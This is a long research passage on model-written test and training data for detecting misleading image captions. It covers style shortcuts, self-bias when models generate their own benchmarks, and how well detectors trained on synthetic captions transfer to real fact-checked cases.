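The most direct remedy is to have the same model write both classes. Wu and colleagues did something close to this in DeceptionDecoded, where GPT-4o wrote faithful paraphrases as well as misleading captions. A detector can't separate these by recognizing model-written text, but it may still find a difference in tone, since "reword this faithfully" and "mislead the reader" tend to produce different prose. Paraphrasing can also shift a caption's meaning, which *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* warns can affect detection. If the paraphrase makes a true caption false, its label is wrong. A collection written entirely by a model also contains no lies written by people.

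Udandarao and colleagues also recommend giving each image several right and wrong captions. With one true caption and four false ones, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time instead of 50%. A weak shortcut that picks the true caption over any single false one 80% of the time would pick it over all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴) if the comparisons were independent. In practice they are not, because a cue like length tends to affect all the false captions in the same way. If a person wrote the true caption and a model wrote the other four, the human one stands out even more, so this remedy only works if the true captions vary in style too.

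A test is much harder to pass on style alone if it requires matching in both directions. Each of Winoground's 400 items has two photographs and two captions, and a model has to find the right caption for each photograph and the right photograph for each caption. Each caption is true of one photograph and false of the other, so its style can't show which photograph it belongs to. A text-only model gives a caption the same score whichever photograph is next to it, so it picks the same caption both times and gets one wrong.

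This is difficult with reversed news captions. The Harrow Bay caption about jeers would need a second photograph in which residents jeered Mayor Brandt at the reopening, and there isn't one. A builder could generate it, but the audit found that models can easily tell generated pictures from real ones, so they could use the image as a shortcut instead of the text. Out-of-context pairs suit the method better because each caption already has a photograph that it correctly describes.

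*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) combines several precautions in a test called SCoDA. GPT-4o-mini polished the wording of the true captions, and each false caption differs from its true counterpart by a single object, attribute or relation, so the two share nearly all their words and are about the same length. The team also removed false captions whose likelihood differed too much from that of the true caption. Even then, GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, scored the true caption higher in up to 75% of comparisons.

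So the team also balanced the questions, using GPT-2, Vera and a grammar model. They repeatedly removed the questions that contributed most to the imbalance, about 1% at a time, until all three models scored close to 50%. In the part of SCoDA that compares full captions with single details, this left 27% to 45% of the questions, depending on the type of caption. Another part has five choices per question, so chance is 20%. In one group of those questions, GPT-2 still picked the true caption only 14% of the time after balancing. The team had decided to keep at least a quarter of the questions at each level of difficulty, and this group was already down to 25%, so they probably couldn't remove any more.

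The remaining questions are still answerable, since annotators got about 94% right on a 1% sample. Four recent models that see the picture got 86% to 90% right on single details, which is good evidence that they use the picture. But Gandhi and colleagues report text-only scores for just the three models they balanced against. SugarCrepe's grammar checker was near chance too, so a better check would be to use a text-only model that played no part in the balancing, preferably one trained on some of the questions and tested on the rest.

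Balancing can also remove cues that are useful outside the test. If real hoaxes tend to be more lurid than news reports, a detector should use that difference, but doing so won't improve its score on a balanced test. That is fine for a benchmark of how well models compare text with pictures, but less so for one meant to predict how many hoaxes a detector will catch.

### What this means for MFC-Bench

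The main text of *MFC-Bench* compares models with people and with each other, but it doesn't report a text-only baseline or describe any GPT-4 paraphrases of the true captions. The sentiment part therefore has only two of the four kinds of caption in the Harrow Bay table: true captions written by people and altered captions written by a model.

No one has measured whether a detector could use GPT-4's style to score well on these 2,000 pairs, but SugarCrepe and the fake-news experiments suggest that it probably could, especially if it trained on some of the pairs and was tested on the others. The models the team tested clearly didn't benefit much from style, because even the best did little better than chance. They had no training on these pairs, so even if they could distinguish the two styles, they had no information about which style went with which label.

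A researcher could check this easily by training a small text-only model on half of the captions and testing it on the other half. If the model scored well above 50%, the researcher could then have GPT-4 paraphrase the true captions without changing their tone, and count how many of the paraphrases the model flags as manipulated.

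## How model-written tests compare with human-written ones

Even if every caption in a model-written test has the right label and style alone doesn't reveal the false ones, the test could be easier than one written by people, or it could favour the model that wrote it. To find out, researchers need a human-written version of the same test. Such pairs exist for reading, mathematics and translation, but there doesn't seem to be one for reversed news captions.

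### Rebuilding two reading tests

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, recreate parts of CondaQA and DROP, two human-written reading tests with questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests understanding of negation. For example, one passage says that adult manatees lack premolars, and the reader has to decide whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how many more dollars one painting sold for than another.

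CondaQA and DROP also contain edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model understood it. Like a sentiment reversal, each edit changes only one thing. CondaQA has three kinds: a paraphrase edit keeps the meaning but drops the negation word, an affirmative edit removes the negation itself, and a scope edit changes what the negation applies to. For example, one passage says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In the scope edit, the guitar burns too, so he can no longer play it. In DROP, a compositional edit adds a step to the question, and a temporal edit changes the order of events.

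Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that CondaQA's human writers had received, but at most a quarter of the resulting questions met the guidelines. They then wrote new prompts, and one of the three researchers checked 16 outputs for each promising version. Results improved when the model wrote eight questions per passage and filtered them in response to further prompts. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning raised the share of valid DROP questions from 43.8% to 75%, but a similar addition lowered the share for CondaQA from 81.2% to 37.5%.

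The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample of 115. For CondaQA questions, the share fell from 81.2% of 16 to 72.8% of 114. These drops aren't surprising, because a prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would produce 16 valid questions in a row about 15% of the time. The team had also tried many prompts and kept the ones that did best on these small samples. Someone who tunes a caption prompt until 16 rewrites look right could easily overestimate its validity rate in the same way.

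Validity varied even more between types of edit. In the final checks, 98.2% of affirmative edits and 96.5% of paraphrases were valid, compared with 88.6% of scope edits, 86% of temporal edits and 65% of compositional edits. A model that is good at one kind of rewriting may therefore be poor at another, even on similar text.

### What sixteen researchers preferred

One of the prompt writers produced the validity figures, so the team also recruited 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students. They saw a generated and a human-written item in random order, chose the one that better met the dataset's specification, and said whether either was invalid. The table gives the results as percentages. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

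| Item | Preferred generated | Preferred human-written | Generated, valid (researchers) | Generated, valid (author) | Human-written, valid (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA paraphrase | 32.3 | 19.3 | 77.4 | 90.3 | 64.5 |
| CondaQA scope edit | 38.7 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 87.1 | 61.3 |
| CondaQA affirmative edit | 20.0 | 19.3 | 83.9 | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| CondaQA question | 35.5 | 32.3 | 64.5 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
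| DROP compositional edit | 18.8 | 34.4 | 78.1 | 53.1 | 84.4 |
| DROP question | 25.0 | 18.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 78.1 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that people often prefer the generated items, but the evidence is weak. Each row covers only 31 or 32 comparisons, so the lead for scope edits is a single item. The lead grows to 57.9% against 21% if we count only cases where the author and the researcher both considered the generated edit valid. But that removes GPT-4 Turbo's bad edits and leaves the bad human ones in, which makes the comparison unfair. I would conclude only that the researchers found the two about equally good.

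In the validity columns, the researchers accepted fewer generated items than the author did in every row except compositional edits. They also rejected about 40% of the human-written CondaQA questions, although CondaQA is a carefully made dataset. The success rate therefore depends heavily on who checks the items, and a second opinion from outside the team is worth having.

According to Gill and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's edits did well because they were simple and followed the definitions closely, while human writers interpreted them more freely and added some flair. Simple edits are easy to approve, but they may also make the test easier.

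### Easier questions, and sometimes a different ranking

To test this, the team paid 59 online workers to answer the generated questions and kept those on which at least two of three workers agreed. The team then ran five models on both versions of each test. The CondaQA columns show accuracy on the original passages, then on whole bundles, where a model must answer correctly for the original passage and all three edits. The DROP columns show how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one, from 0 to 100.

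| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | Whole bundle, human | Whole bundle, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

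The generated tests were mostly easier than the human-written ones. The main exception was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Its CondaQA accuracy barely changed, but its whole-bundle score fell by almost 15 points on the generated tests, taking it from first of the five models to last. GPT-4o rose from last to first on single CondaQA questions.

These samples are small. GPT-4o's two scores correspond to 30 correct answers out of 43 and 37 out of 44, a difference of 14 points with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way. When the team repeated the CondaQA test with a separate chat for each passage, Qwen2.5-72B rose from last place to first, and GPT-4o's gain shrank to about 5 points. In that run, the five models' scores were within 3.4 points of each other on the generated questions, or about two questions out of 59, but were spread over 17 points on the human-written ones. It seems that the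 generated CondaQA questions barely separate these models, so the models' ranking on them is mostly luck.

The DROP differences are larger, at 17 to 24 points, and the five models rank in the same order on both versions. But the human-written DROP questions in this comparison were unusually hard. On 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. DROP's human writers also had to write questions that an older reading model, BiDAF, got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo didn't have to meet this requirement. Part of the gap may therefore come from the requirement and the choice of human questions, rather than from who wrote them.

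Filtering may also explain why the generated tests were easier. Dropping generated questions that people disagreed about removes ambiguous ones, but it probably also removes some that were just difficult. Gill and colleagues wonder whether their step-by-step prompts and filters made the questions more valid but less difficult.

### When rankings carry over

Other researchers have found closer agreement between rankings. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write exam questions about source texts from 12 existing datasets. They then compared 13 models' scores on these questions with the same models' scores on the human-written questions for those texts. When they pooled multiple-choice questions written by several models, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same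 order. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line, was 0.74.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. The ranking correlation was 0.92 for questions by Llama 4 Maverick and 0.25 for those by the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1-mini, a capable OpenAI model, wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that these questions were easy because they were long, and the extra detail helped models find the answer. But the generated questions in CondaQA were easier than the human ones despite being shorter, with an average of 18 words compared with 27, so length alone is not a reliable guide to difficulty.

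These results don't really contradict CondaQA's. The 13 models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to large commercial ones, and even a crude test can put those in roughly the right order, while separating five strong models that perform similarly takes a much better test. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended questions also lowered the pooled ranking correlation to 0.61.

Bommarito (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SHELF*, which used 62,899 model-written documents for library tasks such as sorting texts by subject. Model rankings carried over to real books and catalogue records better than scores did. So a detector that beats another by a wide margin on model-written captions may well be the better one, but its 85% score on those captions doesn't mean it will score 85% elsewhere.

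Errors in the questions also limit model-written tests. In a separate experiment, Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found clear differences between human-made Icelandic tests and synthetic or machine-translated ones, especially when nobody had verified the output.

### How a model profits from its own mistakes

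A test may also be easier for one model than for the others. Self-bias is a model's inflated score on a test that it generated itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measure it by comparing the model with a group of reference models. They first calculate relative performance,

R = model's score / average score of the reference models,

and then define self-bias as

B = R on the model's own test − R on a human-written test.

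In an invented example, a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, so its relative performance is 1.1. If the model scores 50% on a human-written test and the reference models also average 50%, its relative performance there is 1, and its self-bias is 0.1. Dividing by the average adjusts for the possibility that one test is easier for every model. A self-bias of 0.1 therefore means a tenth of the average score, which is six percentage points in this example, rather than ten.

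Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests and used two well-known human-made benchmarks for comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models did relatively badly on the model-written tests, but the team found signs that these models had already seen the human-made benchmarks during training. That would inflate their scores on those benchmarks and make their self-bias look smaller. Public human-written tests are therefore an imperfect basis for comparison, and one advantage of generating a new test is that models have not already trained on it.

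The team then tested three possible causes. To isolate language style, they had each model reword human-written questions and kept the human labels. To isolate the choice of subject matter, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and label the model's own questions, because human annotation on that scale was impractical. To isolate wrong labels, they had the model label human-written questions.

Wrong labels were by far the largest cause of self-bias. In mathematics they produced a bias of 0.092, compared with 0.025 for subject matter and 0.021 for style. They made up 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, which is more than the self-bias of 0.103. The effects must therefore overlap, so fixing the labels would not necessarily remove two thirds of the self-bias.

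A wrong label can raise the score of the model that wrote the test and lower the score of a better model. For example, a model might write an arithmetic problem whose answer is 12 but mistakenly record 15. If it makes the same mistake when it takes the test, its answer of 15 counts as correct, and a better model that answers 12 loses the point.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that this raises scores on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let there be T models. If each model is tested against its own label, the average accuracy is

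E₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ Σᵧ pᵢ(y)².

If the label comes from a model picked at random from the group, it is

E₂ = (1/T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ pᵢ(y) pⱼ(y).

The difference is

E₁ − E₂ = (1/(2T²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²,

and a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, suppose one model answers 15 in 80% of attempts and 12 in the rest, while another answers 12 in 90% and 15 in the rest. Their average accuracy is 75% if each supplies its own labels and 50.5% if the labels come from either at random. The right answer doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. All that counts is that a model agrees with itself more than it agrees with others. The proof covers the average over the group, so a particular model may still gain nothing.

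If this is the main mechanism, self-bias should be small when the answers don't depend on the generator's judgement. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis based on the DSM, the standard American diagnostic manual, is consistent with this. GPT-5.1 scored 0.355 on items it had generated and 0.367 and 0.360 on items from two other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B also scored about the same regardless of which model generated the items. The manual may keep the labels independent of the generator, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

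### Combining several generators

Silencer, the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, relies on different models having different faults. The models share their topic lists, reword each other's questions, and look at each other's answers before choosing a label. Silencer finally pools their tests and gives more weight to those whose results agree with the pool as a whole.

Across three tasks and two ways of generating tests, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the Pearson correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Pooling accounted for most of the improvement. In mathematics, with one of the two methods, improving individual questions raised the correlation from 0.786 to 0.837. Simple pooling then raised it to 0.922, and adding weights raised it to 0.939. In another experiment, the correlation rose from 0.912 with three generators to 0.955 with seven.

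The labels hardly improved, with o3-mini rating 87.7% of them correct before the treatment and 89.2% after it. A pooled test can therefore be almost equally fair to all models even though about one label in nine is wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for comparing models, but it makes the test a poor measure of how accurate any one of them is. The weights have a similar weakness, because a mistake that most generators share will look like agreement.

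### Three models that each came first

Arithmetic problems have a right answer, but somebody has to judge the quality of a translation, and a model that writes the test can also be the judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with fairly scarce training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text scored its translations.

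Each of the three models ranked first on its own translation test, so someone choosing a translation system would have got a different winner from each test. Claude's average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's.

Self-bias here means a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number indicates favouritism. These figures can't be compared with Silencer's. To separate the effect of writing the test from that of scoring it, Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, an independent program that estimates translation quality. Averaged over the four languages, GPT-4.1's bias was −0.294 when it wrote the texts and scored the translations, and −0.239 when it only wrote the texts. Claude's shrank from −0.550 to −0.093, so most of its advantage came from the scoring.

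The scoring part is also more disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that some of the favouritism reported in model judges is an artefact of uncertainty about hard cases, and that it drops substantially with a better baseline. This objection applies less to texts scored by an independent program. Still, Xu and colleagues used the other two models' opinions as a stand-in for true quality, and a human ranking would have been more reliable.

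The writing bias seems to come from repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, the models relied on stock phrases, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. Each model apparently handled its own kind of repetition better. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was at most 0.15 and went in both directions. Selecting the most varied quarter of the texts also reduced the bias.

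On a separate task with chatbot prompts, most of the English results were also close to zero. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba. The English figure isn't marked as statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's models have no self-bias on English text.

### What carries over to rewritten captions

*MFC-Bench* scored GPT-4V and GPT-4o on captions that GPT-4 had rewritten, so self-bias is an obvious concern. No known study has measured it on these captions. The published scores can't show whether it affected the results, because there are no human-written reversals to compare them with. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are also related to GPT-4 rather than identical to it, so any bias could be weaker than the effect that Yuan's team measured.

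The main mechanism from mathematics probably matters less here, because the procedure labelled every rewrite as manipulated without asking GPT-4 to judge it. A detector therefore can't score a point simply by repeating GPT-4's answer to the same question. It could if a builder asked GPT-4 which rewrites were misleading and used its answers as labels. If GPT-4 then wrongly judged the caption about years of delay at the Harrow Bay library to be false, the test would reward detectors that made the same error.

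Style could raise or lower the scores. In a reading test, familiar wording may help a model interpret the question. In a manipulation test, a detector may be less likely to flag a caption written in a familiar style, in which case a model related to GPT-4 would do worse on GPT-4's captions than on human-written ones. The translation results suggest that any such effect is smaller in English than in Bemba, but translating a text is a very different task from detecting manipulation in it.

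The finding that generated tests are easier doesn't fully apply to GPT-4's rewritten captions either. They were hard for every model in 2024, but doubtful labels may be part of the reason. Before measuring difficulty, Gill's team removed questions people couldn't agree on, and nobody has done that for these captions. The difference between validity and difficulty still applies, because checking that GPT-4 followed its instructions can't show whether the resulting test is hard.

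It wouldn't be very expensive to measure this directly. A team could have people, GPT-4 and two unrelated models each write a false version of the same 300 captions. Reviewers would remove versions that don't contradict the source, and the same detectors would then judge all four sets along with the true captions. If GPT-4o's lead over the other detectors were larger on GPT-4's captions than on the human ones, that would be self-bias as Silencer defines it. The detectors would have to do clearly better than chance, because if they were guessing, the ratio of their scores would be close to 1 whoever wrote the captions.

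## Do detectors trained on model-written falsehoods catch real ones?

Model-written captions can also be used to train a detector, but the detector needs to catch falsehoods that people wrote and shared. One such caption, on a photograph of litter at the Glastonbury music festival, said it was taken in June 2022 after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, when it was actually from 2015. The year isn't visible in the picture, and the caption reads like ordinary news.

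Researchers can test a detector on manufactured samples held back from training, on a dataset built by other researchers, or on false captions that fact-checkers found in circulation. A detector trained on the same data can score more than 30 points higher on one of these tests than on another.

### Early tests on real captions

In *Synthetic Misinformers*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained one type of detector on 18 sets of manufactured image-caption pairs. The sets contained out-of-context pairs, pairs with replaced entities, or both, and no language model wrote any of them. The team then tested every version of the detector on COSMOS, which has 850 pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes and 850 true pairs from news organisations.

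Earlier work had reported 88% accuracy on COSMOS, but in those tests the detector received a second caption with each picture. If the first caption was false, the second gave the correct description or explained the error. For example, one false caption describes a trampoline bridge across the Seine, and the second explains that the picture shows a design for an architecture competition. When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the second captions, the best detector that used both picture and text scored 58.1%, where chance is 50%. It accepted 74.4% of the true captions and caught only 41.9% of the false ones.

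The detector scored far higher on manufactured data than on real cases. Trained separately on three versions of NewsCLIPpings, it scored 77.1%, 81.0% and 84.1% on held-back pairs from the same version, but only 54.1%, 55.4% and 53.7% on the real cases in COSMOS. The three COSMOS scores are too close together for their order to mean much, though the lowest came from the version with the highest score on its own test.

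Some detectors also did better without the photograph. After training on randomly swapped names, places and dates, a text-only detector scored 58.5%, and one given both caption and photograph scored 55.7%. The highest score in the comparison, 59.1%, came from a text-only detector trained on a mixture that included such swaps. Its lead over the best detector with photographs was only 17 of 1,700 pairs, but if the detectors with photographs were comparing them with the captions, they should have scored much higher than the text-only ones.

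This didn't happen with out-of-context pairs, where text-only detectors scored between 48.5% and 51.5%. The captions in these pairs are real, so the text contains no trace of tampering. Swapping a name can leave a trace, as when the altered text places the Indian parliament in Bangladesh.

The problem may lie partly in COSMOS. Its true captions come from news organisations and its false ones from claims on Snopes, so the two groups may differ in style. VERITE, which the same research group released next, was meant to prevent this. It has 1,000 real-world pairs: 338 true, 338 miscaptioned and 324 out of context. The group left out cases in which the image or the text alone makes the pair misleading. It also reused material across the classes, so that a photograph appears with both its true caption and a false one. An image-only detector therefore can't tell true pairs from miscaptioned ones,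 though a text-only detector still might, because the captions differ.

### Getting a model to write the falsehoods

In 2025, the group switched from swapping names to having models write the false captions. The march in favour of austerity and the wordy caption about Kigali's shopping centre both come from its dataset, "MisCaption This!". In another rewritten caption, people fleeing a flood were "enjoying a leisurely swim".

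OpenAI's GPT-4o mini often refused to write misinformation, so the team used LLaVA, a downloadable model that accepts images. LLaVA 1.5 had struggled to write coherent or realistic false captions, but version 1.6 could. The team gave it true photographs and captions from NewsCLIPpings, including 35,536 pairs for training. Generating one full set of false captions took 18.3 hours on a single graphics card.

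Refusals can distort a dataset as well as shrink it. If a model rewrites captions about sport but refuses those about elections or massacres, the training data will contain few of the falsehoods that matter most. A milder request may avoid the refusal, but it may also no longer require anything false. MFC-Bench, for example, asked GPT-4 only for the opposite sentiment, and GPT-4 produced the caption about Marty Hahne's rabbit.

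To find a good instruction for LLaVA, the team tried a range of candidates and measured how often a detector judged the resulting captions correctly. A high rate usually meant that the falsehoods were crude, but a low rate didn't always mean that they were convincing. When the team simply asked LLaVA for a caption, the detector was right only 42.5% of the time, but many of those captions were true.

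The detection rate therefore depends on both how subtle the falsehoods are and how many captions are actually false. The team also read samples and chose four instructions, with detection rates of 57%, 62%, 71% and 75%. Detectors trained on captions from the 71% instruction later did best on real cases. The 75% instruction tended to produce more obvious errors, such as placing a protest in Madrid when the crowd is waving Greek flags.

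### A filter that measures length

Some of LLaVA's rewrites, like the one about Kigali, were long but not false. The team therefore dropped any rewrite that was longer than its source by more than a set percentage of characters, along with the matching true pair to keep the classes equal in size.

Setting the limit at zero left only 4.5% of the data, so more than 95% of the rewrites were longer than their sources. A quarter were over 50% longer. A detector trained on all the rewrites could learn to label long captions as false, which would help on LLaVA's captions but not on the one about Glastonbury.

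The filter is easy to apply, but it doesn't check whether a caption is true. The caption about cheers in Harrow Bay has 77 characters, so a 10% limit allows up to 84. "Mayor Ilse Brandt reopens the library in Harrow Bay after years of delay" would pass, even though it may be true. The invented story about residents blockading the library is entirely false, but the filter would remove it because it has 95 characters.

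Even so, the filter helped. The team trained two existing detectors, DT-Transformer and RED-DOT, on each set of captions at seven length limits. On the real miscaptioned images in VERITE, both did best with the 10% limit, which kept only 28% of the data. The team suggests two possible reasons: fewer true captions were labelled false, or the detectors could no longer use length to identify the false ones. The experiment can't separate these effects. Checking a few hundred of the short captions by hand would show how many were still true.

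### High scores on LLaVA's captions, low scores on VERITE

On held-back captions from LLaVA, the detectors did best with no filter, scoring 79% to 83.4%. On VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, the best score was 63.3%, from RED-DOT. Random guessing would score 50%. With only 676 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points either way.

Even 63.3% is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the best result from four instructions and seven length limits, and the team chose it by its score on VERITE itself. With captions from the most successful instruction, RED-DOT averaged 60.2% across the length limits and DT-Transformer averaged 59.2%. Those averages better indicate what another team could expect without real cases to tune on.

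Across training sets, scores on LLaVA's captions and scores on real captions were also slightly negatively correlated, at −0.29 for DT-Transformer and −0.17 for RED-DOT. This is weak evidence that a high score on LLaVA's captions predicts a lower one on real captions. If each figure covers all 28 combinations of instruction and length limit, the 95% intervals run from about −0.60 to 0.09 and from −0.51 to 0.22, and both include zero. The combinations also share much of their data, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, choosing training data by scores on LLaVA's captions would not have helped a team, and might have led it to pick the unfiltered captions.

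One possible explanation for the drop is that detectors trained on this dataset learned to flag model-written text. Journalists wrote the true captions and a model wrote the false ones, and fake-news detectors trained on the same combination learned to do this. People presumably wrote most of VERITE's false captions, so flagging model-written text would not help detect those.

Some of the errors have nothing to do with the training data. These detectors saw only a photograph and a caption and could not look anything up. A fact-checker would date the Glastonbury photograph by finding an earlier copy, but a detector could not tell from a field of litter that the photograph was taken in 2015, even if it had been trained on better captions.

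### Better than swapped names, all the same

The low scores on VERITE don't mean that older training data would have been better. The team built its own detector, LAMAR, and trained it separately on LLaVA's captions, entity swaps and photographs with mismatched captions. LAMAR takes the numerical representations of a picture and its caption and tries to reconstruct the representation of the original, true caption. A second network then uses this reconstruction, the picture and the given caption to decide whether the pair is false.

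| Training data | False captions in the collection | LAMAR on VERITE | Same design without reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's rewrites | 35,536 | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Entity swaps (NESt) | 847,693 | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Mismatched captions (CHASMA) | 145,891 | 59.8% | 56.7% |

A detector trained on LLaVA's captions did better than one trained on a collection of entity swaps more than 20 times as large. The 4.8-point lead amounts to about 32 of the 676 test pairs, which would be weak evidence from a single comparison. However, the team trained 15 versions of its detector on each collection, and every version scored highest when trained on LLaVA's captions, by 1.7 to 7.4 points over the next best collection. All the versions faced the same test, so these aren't 15 independent confirmations, but they show that the result doesn't depend on a single detector design.

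It doesn't depend on LLaVA either. Given the same instruction, two other downloadable models, Molmo and Llama 3.2, wrote captions that brought LAMAR to 65.1% and 64.2%. The team had tuned the instruction on LLaVA, which put the other two at a slight disadvantage.

The advantage nearly vanished when detectors had to sort VERITE's pairs into true, miscaptioned and out of context. The team added out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings to each training set for this task. LAMAR scored 54.2% when trained with LLaVA's captions and 53.2% with the mismatched ones, and chance is about 33%. Of the six other detectors, two did better with the mismatched captions, and three of the other four gained a point or less from LLaVA's. Model-written captions seem to help detectors recognise miscaptioned images in particular, and may do little for detectors that have to handle several kinds of misinformation.

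The two-way test also has equal numbers of true and miscaptioned pairs, which no news feed does. If 50 of every 1,000 posts were miscaptioned and a detector were right 66% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 33 of the 50 but also flag 323 correctly captioned posts, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Such a detector might still help a fact-checker decide what to read first, but it would be far too unreliable for removing posts automatically.

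The team later assembled a newer set of real cases, VERITE 24/25, and LAMAR beat earlier detectors on it too. This result is useful because the original VERITE had already helped the team choose the instruction, and a test set that helped choose the training data can't give an entirely fair score.

### When matching is enough

Training on manufactured out-of-context pairs carries over to real ones much better. LAMAR scored 84.7% on held-out pairs from NewsCLIPpings and 76.3% on VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs, a drop of about eight points.

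This also helps explain the 54.1% on COSMOS. DT-Transformer, the detector from the 2023 study, scored 69.4% on VERITE's out-of-context pairs after training on the same version of NewsCLIPpings. COSMOS probably contains many false captions of other kinds, which are missing from training data made up only of mismatched pictures. A poor score on a mixed set of real cases can mean that the training data covered the wrong kind of falsehood, even if its examples were realistic.

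A detector can do well on real out-of-context pairs without checking any facts. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos describes MUSE, a method that measures how similar a picture is to its accompanying text and gives the result to an ordinary classifier such as a decision tree. MUSE matched or beat leading detectors on NewsCLIPpings and VERITE with less than 1% of their computation. Papadopoulos argues that this success came from surface patterns and questions how the field measures progress.

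Similarity between image and caption is a reasonable clue when the picture is plainly of something else, but it fails when a photograph of a flood in one town is used to illustrate a flood in another. It is also a poor guide to miscaptioned images, where the false caption usually describes the scene fairly well but is wrong about the date, the place or what people were doing. In the LAMAR experiments, MUSE scored 72.0% on VERITE's out-of-context pairs but only 57.7% on its miscaptioned ones. Reversed captions belong with the miscaptioned images, because the mayor, the library and the crowd are all still in the picture.

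### From one research collection to another

Real cases are scarce, so researchers often test a detector on another team's collection instead. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (September 2026) did this with 56,498 examples from three collections. These are MMFakeBench; MiRAGeNews, which contains AI-generated news pictures and text; and VLDBench, which covers disinformation and pairs news articles with images.

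The study combined five ready-made image models, five text models, three simple classifiers and three ways of merging image and text, which makes 225 detectors for each collection. It tested each detector on the two collections it wasn't trained on. The main score is macro-precision, the average of each label's precision. Random guessing gives about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average score | Average for detectors trained on the tested collection | Loss in points |
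|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 54.51 | 62.84 | 8.33 |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 62.56 | 73.17 | 10.61 |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 49.25 | 62.84 | 13.59 |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 52.64 | 73.17 | 20.53 |
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63.25 | 88.33 | 25.08 |
| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 52.03 | 88.33 | 36.30 |

Ranking these results by points lost is misleading. The smallest loss, from MMFakeBench to VLDBench, leaves detectors only 4.5 points above guessing. The loss is small because even detectors trained on VLDBench do badly there. Detectors trained on MMFakeBench and tested on MiRAGeNews lose three times as many points but get the best transfer score in the table.

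Part of VLDBench's difficulty may come from its 64-token limit on input to the text models. Sixty-four tokens is enough for a caption but covers only the opening of most news articles, so the detector would not receive a misleading passage that came later.

The collections also involve different tasks. A detector trained on MiRAGeNews can do well by recognising generated pictures, which helps little with a misleading article illustrated by an ordinary photograph. On VLDBench, such detectors ranked a fake item above a genuine one 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. They may have done poorly because the task was different, even if they were good at the original one.

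These results therefore can't replace a test like VERITE. A detector can fail on another research dataset because the two teams defined misinformation differently, or succeed because they used similar generators, so neither result shows how it would handle the Glastonbury caption.

Better image models helped only a little. Within a single collection, the choice of image model changed macro-precision by an average of 7.5 points, and SigLIP, the best, averaged 79.2%. In the transfer tests, SigLIP still ranked first but averaged only 57.7%, practically level with CLIP. The study trained only the classifiers on top of fixed image and text models. A detector that adapted more of its parts might do better, or it might learn the quirks of its training collection even more thoroughly.

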